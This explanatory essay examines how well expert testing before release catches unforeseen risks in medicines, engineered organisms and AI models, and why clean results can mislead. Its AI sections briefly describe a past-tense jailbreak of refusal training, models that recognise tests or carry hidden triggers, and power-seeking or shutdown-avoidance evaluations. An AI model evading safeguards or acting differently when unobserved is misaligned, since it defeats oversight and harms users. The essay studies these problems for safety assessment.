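# How effective is expert-led testing before release at catching unforeseen risks?

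## What testing before release is, and what makes a risk unforeseen

In pre-deployment testing, experts examine a product before it reaches users or the environment. Drug companies do this with new medicines, biotechnology firms with genetically engineered organisms, and AI companies with their most capable models. When someone worries about a powerful new product, a common answer is that experts will test it first and so will catch any serious danger.

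Expert-led testing before release has several advantages. Testers are specialists, they measure things that ordinary users never would, and they usually expose a few people to a product before it reaches millions. Their results also change what gets released. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

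Testing before release can miss risks because testers mostly search for harms they can name. Tests also last less time, and cover fewer people or places, than the product's later use will. Bengio and colleagues state that testing an AI model before release "cannot anticipate all future failure modes". A product could honestly pass every test and still have a danger that nobody had built a test for. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what the tests consist of.

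### How a medicine gets tested

Developers first test a medicine in the laboratory and in animals. Before testing it in people in the United States, they must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, the application must include animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, trial plans and the results of any earlier research in humans. A team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist then has 30 days to review it. The team can put the trial on hold if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, but it rarely does so. Three phases of human trials follow.

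| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | First evidence of benefit, more on side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, most of the safety data | 25–30% |

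Multiplying the figures in the last column implies that about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering human trials get through all three phases. The rest were not all dangerous, since companies also drop drugs that don't work. The FDA notes that phase 3 trials are more likely to show rare or delayed side effects that earlier studies missed, because they are larger and longer. A fourth phase, with several thousand patients, runs after approval.

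US law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that a drug works, but the amount of evidence that satisfies the FDA has been shifting. The agency's guide still calls for two large controlled trials, although Congress has explicitly allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997 (*FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance*, from the legal-news site Mondaq, 2026). In February 2026, two top FDA officials announced that one trial would become the default. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former officials had concerns about how the two had developed and announced the policy. A revised draft guidance that followed does not explicitly endorse the default, according to Mondaq.

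Practice had changed well before the announcement. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of supporting studies was one. The legal dispute is about proof of benefit, not safety, but phase 3 trials also supply most of the safety data. Unless the remaining trial is made larger, dropping the second means several hundred or several thousand fewer people are observed for side effects.

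The regulator's search for risks continues after approval. In *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019) report that nearly 90% of new US therapeutics come with requirements for further study. However, only 31% of these requirements called for trials, patient registries or studies that follow patients forward in time, which are the designs most likely to give doctors useful information.

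### How an engineered organism gets tested

A released organism can reproduce and cross borders, and its effects may be irreversible. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), since amended, starts from that problem.

In the European Union, anyone applying to release a genetically modified organism must first assess the risks of that organism in the particular environment that will receive it, including indirect and delayed effects. Regulators call this case-by-case assessment. For organisms other than higher plants, the applicant must report the potential for excessive population growth, any competitive advantage over the unmodified parent, the other species that the organism might harm, and a plan for controlling it if it spreads unexpectedly. The organism must then leave containment step by step. A developer might move from a closed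 greenhouse to a small field plot and then to larger ones, and each move depends on a favourable evaluation of the one before. No product may go on sale without satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that its use could affect. A public authority must consent to both experimental releases and sale. Other countries handle this step-by-step process differently.

The European Union also requires a plan for monitoring the organism once it is on the market, both to check whether the assumptions in the risk assessment were correct and to find harmful effects that the assessment did not anticipate. Targeted monitoring, where necessary, covers the effects the assessors identified, and "general surveillance" covers any others. Legislators thus distinguished foreseen from unforeseen harm in law and planned for the possibility that a competent assessment would miss something. General surveillance seems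 less thorough than targeted monitoring, since it can rely on routine crop and veterinary product checks that were set up for other purposes.

### How a frontier model gets tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Testing these models is newer than drug testing and much less standardised, but the practices Bengio and colleagues describe follow a recognisable order.

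The developer first works out which harms to worry about and how they might happen. This is called threat modelling. The next step is evaluation, which uses structured tests to measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Capability evaluations measure, for example, whether the model could aid a cyberattack, while behavioural tests might check whether it gives false information in order to complete a task. A red team, a group of testers who try to make a system fail or cause harm, can adapt its attacks to the model being tested, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. Outside testers sometimes take part, often with less access than the company's own staff.

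The developer reports the test results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model at release, and decides whether to go ahead. Some companies draw on a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Some choose a staged release, giving access to a few users first and to more as evidence accumulates. Many have published if-then commitments, such as adding specified security measures and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon.

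Most testing before release was voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed it, although the European Union and California had begun to make some practices a legal duty. They found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A public authority makes the final decision on releasing a drug or an engineered crop, but for an AI model that decision is mostly the company's. Another difficulty is the evaluation gap, the difference between how a model performs in tests and in use.

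### Known hazards and unforeseen risks

A known hazard is a kind of harm that the testers had named in advance and could look for. An unforeseen risk is a kind of harm, or a route to one, that the testers had not named, even if someone elsewhere already understood it.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most AI testing stays within such lists. It reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and sorts them by whether people were aware of the risk and whether they understood it. It classes 170 of them (81%) as checking for risks fixed in advance and 33 as searching for new instances of familiar risks. Five deal with problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers seldom take up, such as the drop in performance when a model is given data unlike its training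 data. Two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and say the counts are only indicative. Benchmarks are also AI testers' most rigid tool, and a red team can look for risks that aren't on the list. The 81% figure therefore probably overstates how narrow AI testing is as a whole, but it does seem a fair indication of what a good benchmark score covers.

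Risks can also be unforeseen to different degrees. In the most extreme case, nobody has thought of the harm itself. In less extreme cases, testers know about the harm but not the route to it. For example, AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simply putting the request into the past tense got around the training. Every developer had anticipated the harm, but not that a change of tense could lead to it.

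Closest of all are cases in which the testers know both the harm and the route and misjudge the frequency. Strictly speaking these are known hazards, but anyone who relied on the test gets a surprise all the same. Yu and colleagues show how easily it happens with results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, which looks like much the same performance. To estimate exposure in real use, they multiply the share of prompts that the model did not refuse by how often the topic comes up in a collection of real conversations:

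exposure per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries on the topic

For self-harm this gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 100,000 queries. For hate and toxicity it gives 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 7 in 100,000. Exposure differs roughly sixfold between the two categories, even though their scores are nearly equal.

These gradations matter in arguments about whether testing failed, because a defender can describe almost any harm broadly enough that the testers foresaw it ("drugs can damage the liver"), while a critic can describe the same harm so narrowly that nobody could have (this drug, taken with that antifungal, by people over 70). The fair standard is probably to count a harm as foreseen only if the testers wrote it down beforehand in enough detail to look for it.

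### Four ways past a test

A danger can be present in a product and still get past its testers in four ways. The examples here are invented.

- Nobody imagined it. A firm engineers a soil bacterium to break down a pesticide. Assessors check whether it poisons earthworms, how far it spreads and whether its genes move into other microbes. It does well on all counts. The breakdown product turns out to mask the scent by which a wild bee finds its nest, and smell was on no one's list.
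- It was too rare for the size of the test. A migraine drug causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000. The trials enrol 3,000 people and the investigators test everyone's liver, which is exactly the right place to look. The likeliest number of cases among 3,000 people is zero.
- It appeared only in conditions unlike the test. An AI model that handles billing complaints behaves well in thousands of short test conversations. In use it remembers each customer for months, and after a few hundred exchanges it starts waiving charges for the ones who flatter it.
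- Someone noticed it and someone else overruled them. Three volunteers in a trial of a heart drug faint after the second dose, and the trial physician reports it. With the launch two months away, a committee puts the fainting down to a hot ward.

The mismatch between test and use can take an unusual form in AI, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell test settings from real deployment.

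The four kinds are kept separate because they call for different remedies. A trial ten times larger would not have helped in the case of the bee, nor would a more imaginative assessor have helped in the case of the volunteers who fainted. Real cases often combine more than one kind. The heart drug is hard to score because the testers did find the danger, so it counts as a success if the question is what experts can detect, but as a failure if the question is whether testing will protect the public.

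### Detection rates and false alarms

A test's detection rate is the share of the dangers present that it finds. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that doesn't exist or is much smaller than claimed. Neither the detection rate nor the number of false alarms means much alone, since a tester who objected to every feature of every product would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

The detection rate is hard to measure because the total number of dangers is unknown. Suppose testers find eight dangers in a product, and users find two more over the next five years. The detection rate appears to be 8 out of 10, or 80%. If another 30 dangers remain undiscovered, the true rate is 8 out of 40, but the records would be the same in both cases. The 80% is therefore an upper limit, which can only fall as people look harder. This means that better monitoring after release makes a country's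 testing before release look worse.

Expert testing has no single detection rate. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's results can depend heavily on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has access to tools. They add that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they lack access or resources, so a clean report does not imply a low risk. A simple count of risks also gives a mild rash the same weight as a fatal arrhythmia.

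Researchers can get a full list of dangers by planting the flaws themselves, but planted flaws are ones somebody imagined, and they may not resemble the ones nobody did. Researchers can instead follow real products for years, but then they count only the harms that somebody traced back to the product.

False alarms are, if anything, harder to count. When a warning stops or changes a product, nobody sees what the original would have done. The AI companies that added safeguards in 2025 may have prevented a real danger, or their models may never have been much help to someone trying to build a weapon. If no attacks followed, that would be consistent with either explanation.

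## What a clean test result can show mathematically

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on how often failures could be happening. The limit depends mainly on the number of cases tested, and working it out takes only a little algebra. The same algebra applies to a trial of a new drug and a batch of test conversations with an AI model.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails in a fraction p of the cases in which people use it. Each test case then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the luckier a clean run would have to be. Statisticians conventionally stop believing in luck when its probability drops below 5%, so the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves credible is the solution of

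(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent cases with no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If 3,000 patients try a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the ceiling on the rate of liver failure is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, the clean trial is compatible with up to 1,000 cases. Similarly, if an AI model completes 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the ceiling on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that is compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day.

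These figures are upper limits, so the true number may be zero. Other evidence, such as animal studies or experience with similar drugs, may give reason to expect that. But the clean trial alone cannot rule out the 1,000 cases.

The formula also gives the chance that a harm occurs at least once in a test, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The imaginary migraine drug in the previous section harmed one patient in 20,000. A trial of 3,000 people has a 14% chance of including at least one such patient, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 60,000 people. Researchers use similar reasoning to choose the size of vaccine trials. A single case may not be enough to reveal the danger. If the illness also occurs in people who never took the drug, investigators have to notice an excess over the normal rate, which usually takes an even larger trial.

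The word "independent" matters a good deal in AI testing, where testers often collect many replies to the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a template for reporting clean results that includes an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of replies per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the replies to one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 10,000 test conversations were 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, with ρ at 0.5. The effective sample is then about 198, and a rough ceiling is 1.5% instead of 0.03%. Under the template, the developer still reports the exact ceiling on the nominal count, because the standard formula requires a whole number of independent trials, but prints the effective size beside it.

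The template also includes the question of how strongly a clean result favours a safe model over an unsafe one. Suppose a developer would accept a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 1,000. A model with the unacceptable rate is 37% as likely to pass a thousand trials without a failure as a model with the acceptable rate. If the two rates were equally likely before testing, a clean result leaves a 27% chance that the model has the unacceptable one.

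### Systems that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A much-quoted requirement for civil aircraft allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less extravagant than it may sound, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

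In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who were at NASA, worked out how long it would take to demonstrate that a system fails no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. If a system fails at exactly that rate, and the rate is constant, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10 copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years.

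Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to under 0.001. Extending this trend, they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the corresponding estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

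Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures less and less often. In one command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Testing takes much less time when engineers can test inputs far faster than the system receives them in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. Developers can likewise run conversations with an AI model far faster than a single user could, but they cannot so easily outpace all its users combined. Checking whether each answer is correct also takes time, often much more than producing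 it, as Butler and Finelli noted of flight software.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the side of belief. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives a further t hours comes out as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 clean hours are therefore 50:50. Even odds of a billion clean hours require a billion clean hours of testing first. A tester who can run only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million clean hours has to be more or less convinced, before the test begins, that the system will last that long.

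That conviction could come from a good track record, but Littlewood and Strigini found that a track record justifies less of it than people expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%. The same formula applies to a testing regime that has never let a dangerous product through, provided the next product is as similar to the earlier ones as they were to each other.

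Some systems may still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for this reliability came from running a great many copies in service. Their conclusion about testing has since gained some official recognition. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest reliability.

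The argument reached a wider audience through self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how their death rate compared with that figure. The years in the table assume a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

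| What the test drive has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
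| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015, about half of 1% of that distance. Kalra and Paddock call their figures optimistic because they treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, when it had been falling for decades. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone and would need simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

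If a fleet of 100 self-driving cars had no crashes at all, it could take only months to show that they crash no more often than human drivers do. Testing before release is good at measuring common failures like these. It has trouble only with rare failures, which include most of the deaths.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. The contributor argues that nobody would build such a car without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the developers' existing confidence. This seems right, and Littlewood and Strigini framed the matter the same way, but it makes the case for safety depend more on the earlier evidence. The contributor still finds idealised calculations useful because they show when a claim would be too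 strong even under the best conditions.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

This section has so far assumed that the testers found nothing. When they do find failures, the pattern of those failures gives some information about what they missed.

Ecologists have long used such patterns to estimate how many species a survey missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a guide to statistical reasoning, describes how Efron and Thisted applied the idea to Shakespeare, treating his known works as a sample and each word as a species to study the words he knew but never used. It warns that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types". Its formulas show that if there are 10,000 equally common types and a researcher draws 10,000 examples at random, about 3,700 types will not appear.

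The best-known method goes back to Alan Turing, who developed it during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018), which brought the approach to software testing. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a kind not yet seen is

number of kinds seen exactly once / n

To see why it works, suppose we set aside one case from the sample and treat it as if it had just arrived. It would look new only if its kind appears exactly once in the full sample. Repeating this for every case gives the share that would have come as a surprise.

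If kind i has probability pᵢ, the chance after n cases that the next one is of an unseen kind is on average the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all kinds. The average value of the Good-Turing estimate is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). The formulas differ only by one in the exponent, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Suppose that in 10,000 test conversations, some kinds of failure recur and 12 occur only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 12/10,000, or 0.0012. Testers would need about 830 more conversations, on average, to find another new kind. At 100 million conversations a day, about 120,000 would contain a kind of failure not seen in testing. These estimates are good only to within about a third, because the count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16.

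Testers can use this estimate to predict how often new kinds of failure will turn up without having to imagine them. But it doesn't identify those kinds, count them or measure the harm they do. It is also unreliable when no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, because the estimate is then zero. The rule of three is a better guide in that case.

AI testers also have to decide when two failures are of the same kind. They tend to check results as they come in and stop when these look good, which invalidates ordinary confidence limits. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure that stays valid whenever the testers stop. In one version, software compares descriptions of failures and counts one as new if it is not similar enough to any earlier one. In experiments that compared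 the limit with the true probability, the limit held at least 95% of the time, as intended. People still have to define "similar enough", however, and a loose definition makes new kinds of failure look rarer than they are.

### Comparing the lists of two teams

Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of flaws, which nobody knows. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate that total. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a population. They mark a first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in a second.

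With testers, the method works like this. Team A finds 20 flaws in a product and team B, working separately, finds 15. Ten flaws are on both lists. Team B therefore found 10 of team A's 20, which suggests that team B finds about half of what is there. If its 15 flaws are half the total, the total is 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, credits Eick and colleagues with applying this estimate to software inspections.

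Team B may well find half of the flaws that team A could find, but this doesn't show that it finds half of all flaws, because team A's list contains only flaws that somebody was able to find. If the product had another 30 flaws that neither team could have imagined, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 5 remaining flaws, but the true number would be 35.

This can happen even when testers could imagine every flaw. Suppose a product has 20 easy flaws, which each of two teams finds with probability 0.9, and 40 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.1. On average, each team finds 22 flaws, and about 16.6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29 flaws, which would leave fewer than two undiscovered. About 33 of the 60 flaws are actually undiscovered.

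In general, if flaw i has the same probability pᵢ of discovery by either team, and the teams work independently, the estimate comes out at about

true total × (average of pᵢ)² / (average of pᵢ²)

The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the fraction never exceeds 1. It equals 1 only if every flaw is equally hard to find. The more the flaws differ in difficulty, the lower the estimate, and the flaws that nobody thinks of are the hardest to find. Two teams with different specialities can raise the estimate, since a toxicologist and an electrical engineer may share few findings even if they have found nearly everything between them. For unforeseen risks, though, testers are more likely to conclude wrongly that few flaws remain.

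Experimental evidence suggests that separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, which the researchers then ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. The experiment studied the mistakes programmers make rather than how well testers find them, so it is only suggestive about testing teams.

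A few reviews are likely to catch nearly all flaws only if each reviewer has a good chance of noticing each flaw. If three reviewers independently catch 70% of flaws each, together they miss under 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). *Context Engineering* uses similar reasoning when it cites capture-recapture to support its finding that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. But if each reviewer has only a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, three passes have about a 14% chance of finding it.

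### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Testers can put the same question to an AI model thousands of times and measure how close it comes to failing, which they can't do with a patient or a car. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

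They start with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model responds to it with some specified harmful output. Suppose a model refuses a request for a dangerous recipe 999 times in 1,000. In an ordinary test, the tester asks once, almost certainly gets a refusal and records a pass. Repeated sampling would show that the probability of a harmful response is 0.001. Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

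The forecast itself takes a few steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, extreme values tend towards one of three statistical distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the one called the Gumbel. If they do, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a roughly straight line once ψ is large enough.
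3. Fit that line and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries shows how risky the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000 are, and the line then gives a figure for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used an AI model to write 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

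A factor of ten is a wide margin, but for events this rare, a forecast that close can still usefully distinguish one failure a year from one an hour. The forecasts that missed by more than that are more worrying. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

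The method also did reasonably well on another kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. As they acknowledge, a model's choice between two options may not reflect what it would do when acting more freely.

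A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), uses a simpler extrapolation. It takes the share of test queries whose risk stays below a threshold and raises it to the power of the number of queries expected in use. If 99.9% of queries stay below the threshold, the chance that the next 1,000 all stay below it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The paper's check on unseen queries used 30% of a set of 7,725 to forecast the other 70%, a much shorter extrapolation than the hundredfold one in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

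This line of research partly solves the problem of dangers too rare to show up in a test of limited size, but it offers little against dangers that nobody imagined. To measure an elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues had to specify the harmful output in advance, often down to a single keyword such as "bleach". They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers never adapted to the model's answers.

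### What the calculations take for granted

Every method above assumes that the test cases resemble the cases that will come up in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its setting, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They cite industrial projects in which testers reproduced the setting well enough that their predictions held up in later operation. But they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

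Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows how misleading a clean test result can be when the assumption fails. In black-box testing, the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Srivastava considers models that behave differently under a hidden condition, or trigger, that is rare in testing but common in use. Suppose each test conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger, and the tester runs 10,000 conversations. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains it, in which case the model looks exactly like a harmless one. If one conversation in ten contains the trigger in use, and the model then always misbehaves, 100 million conversations a day would produce 10 million failures, compared with the upper limit of 30,000 given by the rule of three.

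Srivastava proves that no black-box method can reliably estimate the risk of such models when the test is expected to contain so few triggers. Choosing each question based on the previous answers does not help unless the tester knows something about the conditions of use. As remedies, he proposes examining the inside of the model, constraining its design or training, and monitoring it after release. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show how many real models behave this way, for example by misbehaving only when their inputs don't look like a test.

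Much smaller differences between test and use can matter too. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. The paper treats this as definitive proof that benchmarks can certify unsafe systems. The figures support that claim, but they don't measure how often benchmarks certify unsafe systems.

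The calculations also assume that testers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(n × s). With 10,000 clean conversations and reviewers who spot one failure in ten, the ceiling rises from 30,000 failures a day to 300,000. A similar adjustment would apply for the chance that the safety argument itself is mistaken, which can easily be larger than the tiny probability of failure calculated from it.

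For an unforeseen risk, s may be close to zero. The assessors of the imaginary soil bacterium could have recorded all 10,000 field plots as clean while bees at the edge of each one failed to find their nests. In that case s is zero, and dividing by it gives no ceiling, however large the trial.

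## Experiments on whether testers find flaws they were not told about

Researchers can plant flaws in a product, give it to testers who don't know what the flaws are, and measure the true detection rate for those flaws.

A good experiment also includes some products without a planted flaw, so that researchers can count false alarms. The experimenters must also avoid leaking clues about the flaws. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, looked for planted flaws in statistical models that make medical predictions. It could only choose inputs and read the resulting predictions. Before starting, the experimenters checked that each flawed model gave output in the same format as its clean version. They also recorded every query and looked for any that tried to inspect the test setup instead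 of querying the model.

Instead of planting flaws, some researchers compare an expert-written list of hazards with recorded incidents, or remove items from a finished list and ask people how much is missing.

### How much people think a list leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something could go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants saw either the full tree or one with three branches removed, and estimated how many of 100 failures to start belonged on each branch. Anyone who noticed the missing branches could account for them by putting more failures under "all other problems".

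Students allowed for very little of what was missing from their tree. Those who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. Students whose tree instead lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches should have put 61% there, but they put 23%.

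Fischhoff and colleagues found that experienced garage mechanics did better but were also insensitive to the omissions. Their estimate for "all other problems" rose only about half as much as it should have. Any of them could presumably have named the ignition as a reason why cars don't start, so they seem not to have used knowledge they had.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. Roughly, people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which causes belong on which branch (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The right remedy depends on the explanation. More time and some prompting might help people who can't think of the missing causes, while people who trust the tree too much might do better if they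 never saw it.

A safety committee that reviews a company's list of hazards is in much the same position as these participants, so its opinion that the list looks complete is probably weak evidence that it is. The members might learn more by writing their own list before they read the company's. The experiment is limited as evidence about testing because participants only estimated how much was missing, with no car to examine and no reason to search.

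### Hazard lists compared with hospital incidents

Hospitals list hazards with a method called failure mode and effects analysis, which the aerospace and car industries also use. Staff from different professions work together to map the steps of a process and list what could go wrong at each one. They then score each failure for severity, probability and how easily someone would notice it.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked how complete such lists of possible failures were. In 2009, two teams at different hospitals in the same English health service trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl and colleagues compared the results with the trust's incident reports from the previous three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed.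 Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route for the drug.

Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure in the database, and the reports were on file before the teams met. The teams had also understood the process, since a researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists around the wards saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped. Shebl and colleagues concluded that such teams probably need sources of information beyond their own experience, and the incident database would have been an obvious choice.

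The teams' warnings also seemed exaggerated compared with the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams rated the severity of most of these failures at 5 to 7 out of 10, but the matching incidents had caused minor harm or none. The warnings were not necessarily false alarms, since hospital staff don't report every error and the teams may have known the true frequency better.

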